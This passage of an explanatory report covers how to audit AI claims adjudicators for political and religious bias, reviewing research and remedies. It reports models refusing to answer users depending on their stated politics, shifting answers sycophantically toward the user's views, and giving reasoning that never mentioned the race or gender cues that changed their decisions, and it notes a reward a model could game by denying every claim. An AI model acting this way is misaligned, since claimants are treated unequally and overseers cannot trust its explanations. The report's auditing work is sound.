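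The researchers counted only 12 to 18 per cent of the emails as free of religious bias, their term for religious wording such as a reference to stewardship or a line of scripture. All the emails whose prompts mentioned no religion were neutral, and excluding them lowers the neutral share to roughly 7 to 13 per cent. But asking for an email from "a Muslim financial advisor" to a Christian client gives the model an obvious reason to mention religion, so the high rate of religious wording is not very surprising.

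When the adviser was religious and the prompt did not give the client's religion, the models used the adviser's faith to appeal to the client in 21 of 27 scenarios, although nothing in the prompt indicated that the client shared it. Each scenario combined an adviser's religion, a financial decision and a model.

Khan and colleagues say they did not study whether the substance of the advice changed. Even if it did, different advice can be appropriate. A Muslim client who avoids paying interest may want to hear about a Sharia-compliant mortgage, and an adviser who left it out would serve him badly. An insurer assessing the same man's claim for a burst pipe has no such reason to consider his religion. The 12 to 18 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point gap in loan approvals.

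The study is more relevant to adjudicators that write letters or summaries. A model that attributes a religion to a client who never stated one could do the same to a claimant, and an official might then read about a religion that isn't in the claimant's application. Auditors can check for this by taking files that contain no viewpoint cue and searching their summaries for any mention of religion or politics.

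### What a claims audit looks like

The closest existing template for an insurance audit varied gender, not viewpoint. *Beyond the Binary*, by Huang, Shamim and colleagues, started with 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the accident and details of the car and the policy. Six models acted as claims assessors: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each claim, a model judged how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay.

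The form gave the claimant's gender as male, female, non-binary or "not specified". Huang and colleagues also varied whether the file included a name and whether it included a written account of the accident. There were 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 assessments in all. The researchers compared every pair of gender entries on every outcome, and nine of the 432 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing.

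Seven of the nine came from GPT-4o. When the file had a name but no written account, GPT-4o paid claimants of unspecified gender $147 more on average than men, $242 more than non-binary claimants and $288 more than women. It also paid men $128 more than women. When the file had both a name and a written account, no model showed a significant gap between men and women. An audit that compared only men and women, using only complete files, would have found no significant difference.

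GPT-4o's preference for "not specified" may have little to do with gender. Each gender entry came with a single name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), and the preference was no longer significant when the researchers removed the names. The model could have favored the name Taylor, which was paired with "not specified". Using many names for each entry, as Gaebler and colleagues and others have done in hiring audits, would settle the question. A viewpoint audit likewise needs several churches, clubs and party branches for each viewpoint.

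Eight of the nine significant differences were in the amount paid. The other was in eligibility, where Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91.2 per cent of non-binary claimants eligible, against 89.4 per cent of those whose gender was unspecified, when the file had a written account but no name. The amount paid, like the length of a criminal sentence, can change on any claim, so an auditor of an insurer should measure it as well as the approval rate.

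Huang and colleagues found no significant differences for Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude models, and call them "broadly fair". But they did not run equivalence tests, and the smallest significant gap for any model was $128. By their figures, a mid-sized American car insurer handles more than 165,000 claims a year. If one claim in twenty revealed a viewpoint that the model disfavoured, a gap of $100 per claim would cost those claimants more than $800,000 a year in total.

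A viewpoint cue fits most naturally in the written account of the accident. Each version could say that another car swerved into the driver's lane as she was going home from a different place: a Republican meeting, a Democratic meeting, a church group, a humanist group or a chess club. The photograph, the damage and the policy would stay the same. Where the driver had been doesn't affect the cost of repairs, so the average payment should be the same in every version.

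## Does a model's political leaning predict how it treats people?

Very few audits have varied a claimant's politics, so one might instead use a model's own opinions to predict that right-leaning claimants will do worse than left-leaning claimants with the same case. This prediction assumes that language models lean left and that a judge's leaning affects how they treat people.

There is some evidence that people's political leanings affect how they judge others. Abel and colleagues, for example, found partisan bias in hiring. But a language model doesn't belong to a party, and its answers about abortion or taxes may have little to do with how it assesses a claimant's file.

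### How far left do models lean?

The answer depends on the comparison. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to pretend to be a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or a voter. They gave the models the same questions the real people had answered, then used statistical methods from political science to place both on the same scales.

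| Compared with | Questions | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | Mostly between the two parties on the main axis, but liberal on civil rights and social justice |
| Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
| Voters | 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey | All on the Democratic side |

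Roberts and Kennedy are moderate conservatives, so a model can be to their left and still be near the centre. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, partly because so many rulings are unanimous or nearly unanimous. The models' liberal lean is much clearer when they are compared with voters. The most liberal models were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative models were close to the average weak Democrat.

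A model's position can also change with the task and the issue. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills but among the most liberal when answering as a voter. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues in the voter survey, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

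Neutral rewording of the survey questions changed the answers fairly little, but politically loaded words changed them more. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for three closed ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the answers also depend on who appears to be asking.

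The first premise is therefore broadly right for American politics, but a single leaning score omits a lot. The score is also based on questions that divide people politically, unlike the question of whether a worker gave adequate notice.

### What do the companies' own tests measure?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly worded liberal to strongly worded conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 (very biased) for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side.

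The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than OpenAI's earlier models, of which o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure is of little use to a claims agency because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. The grader also scored answers one at a time, so a letter refusing the warehouse worker's appeal could look neutral even if the model would have approved the same appeal from a member of another party.

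Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares the answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay arguing for a Democratic healthcare policy and one arguing for a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
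| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic was grading its own products, but when GPT-5 graded a sample, its grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92 per cent of the time. Anthropic has continued this kind of testing, and its safety report on a later Claude model includes a section on political even-handedness.

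Both companies' tests vary the topic and slant of a request, but neither varies a claimant. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that developers' tests tend to vary the prompt and not the user. Someone who wants an essay defending a Republican policy might be a Republican, a student or a debating coach, and the model isn't deciding anything about them. A model could defend either party's policies equally well and still doubt the Republican volunteer's account of her notice. Llama 4 Maverick's low score is a reason to test it carefully, but it does not show that the model would refuse Republicans' claims more often.

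### Do party labels change how a model reads a statement?

In an early experiment, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models classify 200 sentences about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They presented each sentence both without a party label and with each of four party labels.

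The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a sentence positive with the Green label than with no label, and 6.7 points more likely with the label of the centre-left Social Democrats. With the far-right Freedom Party's label, they were 15.9 points less likely to call a sentence positive and 17.2 points more likely to call it negative.

A model with no political leaning could produce the same effect, so these results do not show that the models approved of left-wing parties. The models were interpreting sentences, and a party's record is reasonable evidence of what it means by one. One of the sentences was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", which a reader might well interpret differently coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party.

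In an earlier experiment, ten human coders reacted to the Green and Freedom Party labels but not to those of the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that labels influence models more than people, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Green label raised positive classifications by 22 points among the human coders, and by either 14 or 46 points among the models, depending on the statistical method.

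These four models are now old, but the same mechanism could affect a claim. Suppose the warehouse worker wrote, "I told them I might not make it in." A model would have to interpret that as either notice or a threat to skip work, and it might use her party to choose. Party was relevant to the question in the Austrian study, but it would not be here, and the resulting error could hurt supporters of either party.

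### What do exchange rates between lives show?

Another way to measure how a model values people is to make it choose between them. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study published by the Center for AI Safety, derived such values from large numbers of forced choices between two outcomes. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more reliably the model prefers it. For outcomes that affect N people from a particular group, they fitted the curve

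utility = a × ln(N) + b.

If saving 10 people from one group has the same utility as saving 200 from another, the exchange rate between the groups is 20 to 1. GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of about 20 to 1 in favour of Nigerians over Americans.

In November 2025, the pseudonymous researcher Arctotherium (2025) applied the method to newer models and to political affiliation. According to the researcher's summary, most of the models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists, and Claude strongly preferred communists.

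These findings are some evidence for the second premise, since they concern people rather than policies. *Utility Engineering* also found that the preferences become more coherent as models get larger, and that models tend to choose the outcomes they rate highest in open-ended decisions. If so, the same preferences might affect how a model decides a close claim.

The size of the rates is less informative than it looks. When the two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

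e^((b₁ − b₂) / a).

If the number of people has little effect on a model's choices, a is small, and a modest preference produces a large rate. When the two values of b differ by 0.6, the rate is about 2.7 to 1 if a is 0.6, but about 20 to 1 if a is 0.2. A rate of 20 to 1 therefore does not mean that the model would treat one group 20 times better in any other decision.

Forcing a model to choose between people can also create a preference that would not otherwise affect anything. When Lukk's models could divide money between people with identical hardship appeals, the typical model split it equally every time. An official deciding an unemployment appeal doesn't have to rank the claimant against anyone, and has rules and evidence to apply. "Capitalist" is also a poor substitute for "Republican" in a claim file, because it can suggest a wealthy owner as well as a political opinion. A low value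 for capitalists might therefore reflect sympathy for poorer people.

### What happens when users reveal their politics?

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing how models treat individuals, because they varied the user's politics and kept the question the same. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six systems. Each user revealed a view over several messages without naming a party, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

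Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the system declined to give its own view, even if it described both sides at length. The table shows the results for abortion. The last column gives estimates from a straight-line fit across five types of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| System | Answers refused | Who met more refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Strong conservatives, by about 12 points |
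| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Strong conservatives, by about 12 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Strong conservatives, by about 24 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | No clear difference |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Strong liberals, by about 24 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | Nobody, since it refused everyone |

GPT-5.5 and Mistral fit the argument that a model's leaning predicts how it treats people, since they gave mostly liberal answers and refused conservatives more often. The other models fit it less well. Grok's answers leaned conservative, but it refused both sides about equally. Claude gave its view in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and only 3 per cent of those to everyone else, but the views it gave strong conservatives were a mix of liberal and conservative.

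The pattern also changed with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96 per cent of the time whatever the user's view. On climate change, Gemma took a position in about half its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96 per cent of its answers to other users.

A model's average political position can change little even when its treatment of liberals and conservatives changes substantially. In February 2026, Grok 3 gave its view on abortion mostly to liberals, and only after repeated pressing. By July, Grok 4.3 was answering conservatives much more often and had stopped adapting its answers to liberals. With refusals counted as the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale, the average position moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. The February conversations were not part of the preregistered study, but both versions received the same script.

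Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead placed a short biography of the user before each survey question, varying the user's stated ideology, race, gender, age and education. In three models, refusals on the first attempt differed substantially by the user's stated ideology.

| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
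| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but comparing both groups with neutral users suggests different reasons. Llama 3.1 8B refused conservatives about as often as neutral users, and refused liberals less often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused both political groups more often than neutral users, and conservatives most of all. An auditor who compared only conservatives with liberals would miss this difference.

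The other models showed smaller gaps or failed in a different way. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 per cent of the time overall, with no clear gap by ideology, and the remaining open-weight models in this part of the study refused less than 1 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often described the issue without giving the requested rating. Even after retries, it gave no usable rating for 47 per cent of prompts with conservative users and 37 per cent of those with liberal users.

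The two experiments produced opposite results for Claude models. Opus 4.8 was more willing to answer conservatives, and Haiku 5.5 was less willing. The methods also differed, since one experiment used a conversation and the other a stated label, and they counted refusals differently. Neither result supports a general statement about how Claude treats conservatives.

When the models did answer, their answers shifted towards the user's politics. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education in every model for which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared them. That is partly because the questions were political, so a user's ideology was the most obvious clue to the answer they wanted. Still, an audit that varied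 only race and found no difference would be poor evidence that a model ignores politics.

### From conversations to claims

These experiments show that models can detect a person's politics and treat them differently because of it. That is a good reason to test AI adjudicators for viewpoint bias, but it doesn't show that they deny more claims from one side. Declining to give an opinion on abortion does the user very little harm, and many people would prefer a chatbot that declined, but refusing an unemployment appeal costs the claimant money. The tasks also differ, because a model deciding an appeal has a legal standard to apply and no reason to give political opinions.

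One reason a model might favor people who don't share its political leaning is deference to the user. A left-leaning model that adapts to its user might be more likely to tell a conservative tenant that she qualifies for legal aid.

The other possibility is overcorrection, where training a model to avoid favouring the left might make it favour the right in some situations. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer without being identifiable as liberal or conservative, and to respect both traditional and progressive values. In Timoneda's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was more willing to answer conservatives. That would be consistent with overcorrection, but the experiment can't establish the cause.

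The same training may produce both a model's political leaning and its restraint. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning moved all three to the left, by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about seven points apart. Models also learn much of their deference to users and their caution about sensitive traits during this later training. A model that moved further left might therefore have also become more careful about treating people equally, or more inclined to please the user.

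Few tests of decisions about people have involved politics, and their results are inconclusive. In the hiring task by Weeber and colleagues, the small Qwen model marked down registered Republicans, which fits the argument. But the results on Communist defendants in China are weak evidence of how models treat the American left and right.

So the first premise is mostly true, and the second is true only in the weaker sense that political cues affect models' behaviour. The conclusion remains unproven, so an agency that chose the most centrist model could still find that it treats Republicans or Democrats worse.

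Researchers could test the prediction by measuring the political leaning of many models and the signed gap in each one's claim decisions, then checking whether the two are correlated. Even if the correlation were as strong as 0.5, they would need about 29 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and more if they measured the gaps imprecisely. A correlation of 0.5 would also mean that leaning explained only a quarter of the variation in models' gaps, so an agency would still have to audit the model it planned to use.

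## Which remedies reduce unequal treatment?

An agency whose audit finds unequal treatment can change the information the model receives, its instructions, or how much of the decision it makes. It can also alter the model itself, or leave the model alone and catch doubtful rulings before issuing them. Almost all the evidence on these remedies concerns race and gender. No published study appears to have tested any of them on a claimant's politics or religion, so an agency that adopts one will have to repeat its audit afterwards.

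### Removing the cues

Blinding means removing viewpoint cues from a file before the model processes it. Finding all the cues is difficult, but if they are all removed, the model can't favour a viewpoint because it receives the same text whatever the claimant believes.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a loan, a promotion or asylum. Each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped, so neither sex had the better case overall. The models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. Deleting the field stating each person's gender but keeping the names reduced this to 54.1 per cent, so women's lead over men fell only from 12.8 points to 8.2. In a similar test of ethnicity, the gap was tiny to begin with, and deleting the field eliminated it even though the names remained.

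Deleting names may not be enough to prevent unequal treatment. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing names and pronouns would also have left the gendered wording in the résumés that Keita and colleagues tested.

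Viewpoint has even more ways to leak. Suppose software deletes every party and religion from a claim file. The file might still contain these details:

| Part of the file | What remains |
|---|---|
| Employment history | Five years as a bookkeeper for a diocesan school |
| Bank statement | Monthly donations to a gun-rights group or an abortion-rights charity |
| Timesheets | Early finishes every Friday in winter |
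| Appeal letter | "They let me go for refusing the jab" |
| Reference | A letter giving the street address of a mosque |

Language models are good at using such clues. According to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), two widely used models could reliably identify people's politics from posts on Debate.org and Reddit, even when the posts were not explicitly political. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), researchers ran online comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed names, places, organisations, dates and ages. GPT-4 still inferred personal attributes from the remaining text more often than the researchers expected.

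Heavier redaction removes more clues to the claimant's viewpoint, but also more of the claim. In *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well AI can hide sensitive information, three rounds of redaction by GPT-4.1-mini scored 75.2 per cent for security but only 47.0 per cent for utility. In one redacted letter, a supervisor recommends an award for someone's efforts without saying what the efforts were. A referee could not decide an appeal from a file redacted like this.

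Replacing details usually removes less useful information than deleting them. For example, changing "the county Republican Party" to "a local organisation" preserves the record of how many hours the warehouse worker volunteers. The agency can then ask a different model to guess each claimant's party from the redacted file. If two parties are equally common and the model guesses correctly 70 per cent of the time, the redaction has left too much in. The audit also has to include faint cues like those in the table, because two versions that differ only in the party's name would be identical after redaction.

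Rozado recommends monitoring outcomes by group even after masking. To monitor outcomes by viewpoint, an agency would need some record of claimants' beliefs, which it should keep from everyone who decides claims.

### Telling the model to ignore them

Telling the model not to discriminate would be simpler than redacting the file. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues got good results this way with Claude 2.0, using short descriptions that varied race, gender and age. One instruction stated that the law forbade considering protected characteristics. Another explained that the profile included them only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to imagine a redacted version. With either instruction, the average bias fell to about 0.15 on the log-odds scale, and the decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. But a bias of 0.15 shifts an even chance of approval by nearly 4 percentage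 points, so the model could still fail an audit of borderline cases with a 2-point margin.

Karvonen and Marks used four such instructions in their 2025 hiring tests, including one taken from Tamkin and colleagues. All four worked in short prompts but failed once the prompts included realistic context, such as a company description. Some combinations of model, context and instruction left gaps of up to 15 points between racial or gender groups.

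The models' explanations did not reveal the unequal treatment. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned either trait.

The two studies used different models, so context may not explain all of the difference between their results. But Karvonen and Marks found that the same instructions worked without the added context but failed with it. A claim file has plenty of context, so this result is the better guide for an agency.

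Instructions can also have side effects. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios and varied race and gender. They measured how far each model's answer was from its answer when the scenario omitted those traits. The table gives the average distance in log odds, ignoring direction.

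| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Answer from a redacted copy in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers. Part of the change was a general shift towards "yes", which helps all groups, so it does not show that every instruction made the models more discriminatory. The first three instructions reduced the differences between groups somewhat, though both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, no significant difference between groups remained. But an instruction that changes the overall approval rate also changes who gets a benefit, so the agency would have to check accuracy again.

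### Revealing belief only where it matters

Some claims require the adjudicator to know what the claimant believes. If the warehouse worker refused a Saturday shift because she is a Seventh-day Adventist, her faith is relevant to only one issue in her case. A two-stage process can separate that issue from the others.

In the first stage, a model reads a version of her file that omits her religion. It decides whether she earned enough to qualify, whether she warned her employer, and whether she is looking for work on other days. The system locks those findings. In the second stage, a fresh session receives only the evidence about why she refused the shift, such as her statement, her pastor's letter and her employer's reply. It decides only whether she honestly believes that her religion forbids Saturday work. Ordinary code then combines the findings from both stages, treating the refusal as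 justified if the second session finds that she does.

The fresh session matters because a model can't reliably disregard something it has already read. In the last row of the table, the models were given a redacted scenario, but they had seen the original earlier in the conversation. Christian and Mazor also gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only a properly redacted scenario. The models mostly adopted that answer, and no significant difference between races or genders remained.

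The models were worse at arranging their own blinding. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24 per cent of cases, and a third of those requests revealed the person's gender through pronouns. The models also sometimes overruled the copy. In a separate test on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83 per cent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. An agency should therefore redact files with separate software, and should not send the blinded findings back to a model that has seen the whole file.

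The second stage can still be biased, because it judges the belief itself. It needs its own paired-case audit, for example comparing an Adventist and a Jewish claimant who refuse the same shift. The file used in the first stage can also hint at the claimant's religion, since only a few religions are likely to explain a refusal to work on Saturdays. The redacted file could say "one day a week" instead. Whoever divides the file sees all of it, and could leave a helpful fact out of both parts.

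The process would help less with asylum claims. An applicant's religion may bear on whether and why the police were looking for her, and on whether she could live safely in another region, so the first stage might cover only her identity, her travel dates and whether her documents are genuine. No published study appears to have tested a process like this on any kind of claim.

### Giving the model less to decide

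A model has less opportunity to favour anyone when the file already contains most of the answer. For *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for advice such as how much to offer for a used car. They used 40 names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and collected 168,000 responses to 42 prompts.

When the prompt gave no other information, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for a car or bicycle if the seller's name sounded Black. Stating the make, model and year narrowed the gap. But for a house, adding a description introduced a racial gap. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. When the prompt gave an estimated value, such as $15,000 for the car, the offers became nearly identical for every group. Such numbers also removed the gaps in most of the other scenarios.

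An insurer could use this by putting an independent repair estimate in the file before the model proposes a payment, but the estimate must be fair. In the hiring scenario, the number was the candidate's previous salary, which would pass on any discrimination by an earlier employer. Similarly, an assessor who noticed a political bumper sticker could give a biased estimate.

No such number exists for deciding whether the warehouse worker gave adequate notice, but the agency can still limit the model's role to extracting facts. Suppose the rule requires her to tell a supervisor at least two hours before her shift. The model records whom she told, when and in what words, and quotes the passage that supports each answer. Ordinary code checks that the quotations appear in the file and then applies the rule. The Missouri legal-aid tool only partly limits its model's role in this way, since the model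 still determines whether the tenant qualifies.

Her party can't bias the code, and an auditor can compare the facts extracted from two versions of her file more easily than two pages of reasoning. But the model still has to interpret what she wrote, and her party could affect that interpretation, as party labels did in the Austrian manifesto experiment.

Strict rules also have a drawback. An agency applying them would have to refuse a worker whose phone was stolen on the way to work. An exception for "good cause" would let the agency excuse her, but it would also bring back the judgement that the agency wanted to avoid. Nobody appears to have measured how much this division of labour reduces bias in claims.

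### Changing the model itself

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction along which the model represents race, and they found one for gender in the same way. While the model made its decisions, they moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction:

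v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u measures how far the activation lies along u, and b is the midpoint. The rest of the activation stays the same.

In the realistic hiring tests where instructions had failed, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced bias from college names, although the researchers had derived the directions from a different set of texts. That is an advantage over redaction, which would have to find each such clue in the file. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Mistral Small to 3.7 points for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

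A related technique was less effective in lending. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested open-weight models from 2024 on mortgage applicants who differed only in race. Adjusting the models' activations reduced the gap in loan terms between Black and white applicants by about a third on average, and by up to 70 per cent. Cook and Kazinnik prefer this approach to instructions, which they think may hide a bias without removing it.

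Both techniques require access to the model's internals, so an agency that rents a closed model can't apply them itself. Extending them to viewpoint would also raise new problems. Karvonen and Marks tested two categories each for race and gender, but there are many religions. A direction for party might also capture region or education. Removing the direction for religion could prevent the model from understanding the warehouse worker's Saturday claim, so the agency would have to turn the edit off for the second stage of the two-stage process.

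Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, addressed politics directly by further training a model with reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the judge, scores the first model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Half of the 1,000 training prompts asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing policy or figure was. The judge scored these answers for helpfulness, which discouraged the model from answering fully for one side and hedging for the other.

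The other half asked the model to describe a political topic. The judge compared each answer with two reference answers, one slanted to the left and one to the right, and the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness.

An answer midway between the references scored 4 for balance, and one as slanted as either reference scored 1. A useful answer scored 3 for helpfulness, an evasive one 1 and a broken one 0. The reward was the product of the two scores, so a balanced and useful answer earned 12, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a useful but slanted one 3. Without the helpfulness score, the model could have earned the full reward by giving balanced but evasive answers.

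The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The last two rows give the paper's averages, converted from a logarithmic scale into exchange rates between lives, where 1 to 1 means equal value.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced wording on opposing topics | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on opposing topics | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | 82% | 98% |
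| Average exchange rate, political groups against moderates | 28 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Average exchange rate, religious groups against atheists | 2.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Instructing the model to be even-handed achieved much less. Anthropic's prompt for this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for balanced wording from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent.

As a side effect, the training moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. The model's refusal rate on Anthropic's test also fell from 4 per cent to zero. The method needs balanced reference answers, because a model trained on a lopsided pair would learn a lopsided idea of balance. When the researchers considered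 GPT-5.5 as a source of references, more than half of its left and right answers were too similar to use.

The exchange rates are the most encouraging result for claims, but they are a poor guide to how a model will rule on a claim, because Phan and colleagues varied the topic of a request and never the claimant. A developer could adapt the method by training on matched pairs of claims and rewarding the model for ruling the same way on both. The reward would also have to depend on the rulings being correct, or the model could get it by denying every claim.

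### Running each live case with the viewpoint swapped

An agency can also keep a biased model and check each decision. It runs each case that reveals a viewpoint through the model twice, once as filed and once with the viewpoint swapped. The agency issues the ruling if both runs agree and sends the case to a person if they differ. In the earlier example, the rulings differed in 150 of 2,000 pairs, so a person would decide 7.5 per cent of the cases.

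This makes the automatic rulings equal even though the model remains biased. Suppose the model approves the warehouse worker's appeal 60 per cent of the time with one party in the file and 45 per cent with the other. The system runs both versions whichever party she supports, so her chances of each outcome are the same either way. Both runs approve her appeal 27 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.45) and both refuse it 22 per cent (0.40 × 0.55). In the remaining 51 per cent, her case goes to a referee.

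The extra work is manageable. If 10,000 of an agency's 100,000 yearly files reveal a party, the check requires 10,000 extra model runs and about 750 human reviews, which would take 500 hours a year at 40 minutes each. Inconsistency in the model, rather than bias, would trigger many of these reviews, but it makes sense to send a claim to a person when the model can't decide it consistently.

The check works only if the swapped file resembles one that a supporter of the other party would have sent. If the software changes "Republican" to "Democratic" but leaves in a gun club and a remark about vaccination, the model might refuse both versions because of those details, and no one would review the case. Religion is harder to swap than party because there are more alternatives, and each extra version means another run and more disagreements.

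The reviewers may also be biased, as participants were in the hiring experiment by Abel and colleagues. If reviewers approved one party's flagged appeals 10 points more often than the other's, the overall gap would be 0.75 points. That is smaller than many model biases, but it would recreate part of the problem the check was meant to solve. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that putting a person in an advisory role is not a sufficient safeguard.

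Referees should therefore receive a redacted file that leaves out both of the model's drafts and the reason for the referral. Also sending them some cases where the two runs agreed would make that reason harder to guess.

Blinding a plain party label achieves the same equality as swapping it, with half as many model runs. Swapping is more useful for details that the agency can't remove without damaging the file, and it provides a continuous record of which way the model leans.

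### A testing programme for a claims agency

An unemployment agency could redact obvious viewpoint cues, use the two-stage process for religious objections to work, and run the swap check on files where redaction would remove too much. It would then need to test the whole system, including the redaction software and the referees.

The state auditor hires an outside team, and neither the agency nor the vendor chooses the test cases. People from different parties and religions check that the paired cases are fair. The contract gives the team the exact version of the system that the agency will use and requires the agency to keep every input and output until the appeal period ends, because missing records hampered the investigations of both FEMA and the IRS.

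The team tests the system before launch and once a year after that. The agency reviews the swap check results every month.

The main comparison is between Republican and Democratic claimants. A system passes only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the signed gap in their approval rates lies within 2 percentage points of zero for each of four common types of claim, and within 1 point for all four together. If the two claims in a pair get different decisions 10 per cent of the time, an even-handed system would have roughly a four-in-five chance of passing with about 3,250 pairs of each type. The team applies similar limits to follow-up questions and delays, and tests religion and faint political cues with separate sets of pairs. The audit counts only if it also detects a planted disparity of 2 points.

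If a gap passes but is statistically significant, the agency still has to publish it and look for the cause.

The agency publishes the test plan before the test begins. After the test, it publishes the system version, the number of pairs with each combination of outcomes, the signed gaps with their intervals, the noise floor and any failed tests. The team keeps the current test files private so that developers can't train a model on them, and releases each set once a new one has replaced it.

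A claimant can appeal a refusal without first proving bias. The refusal letter explains what the AI did in the case. The claimant can obtain the text the model read and everything it wrote, and can ask for a new decision by a referee who sees neither the model's draft nor any viewpoint that is irrelevant to the claim.

She can also ask the agency to rerun her case with each party in the file. Reliably detecting a 15-point gap in the warehouse worker's case would take about 170 runs of each version. If the reruns show a gap, the agency withdraws the ruling and the outside team examines similar claims.

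**What triggers a retest.**

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or changes to the instructions, search database or settings | Full audit before the change takes effect |
| A change in the law or the claim form | New audit of the affected types of claim |
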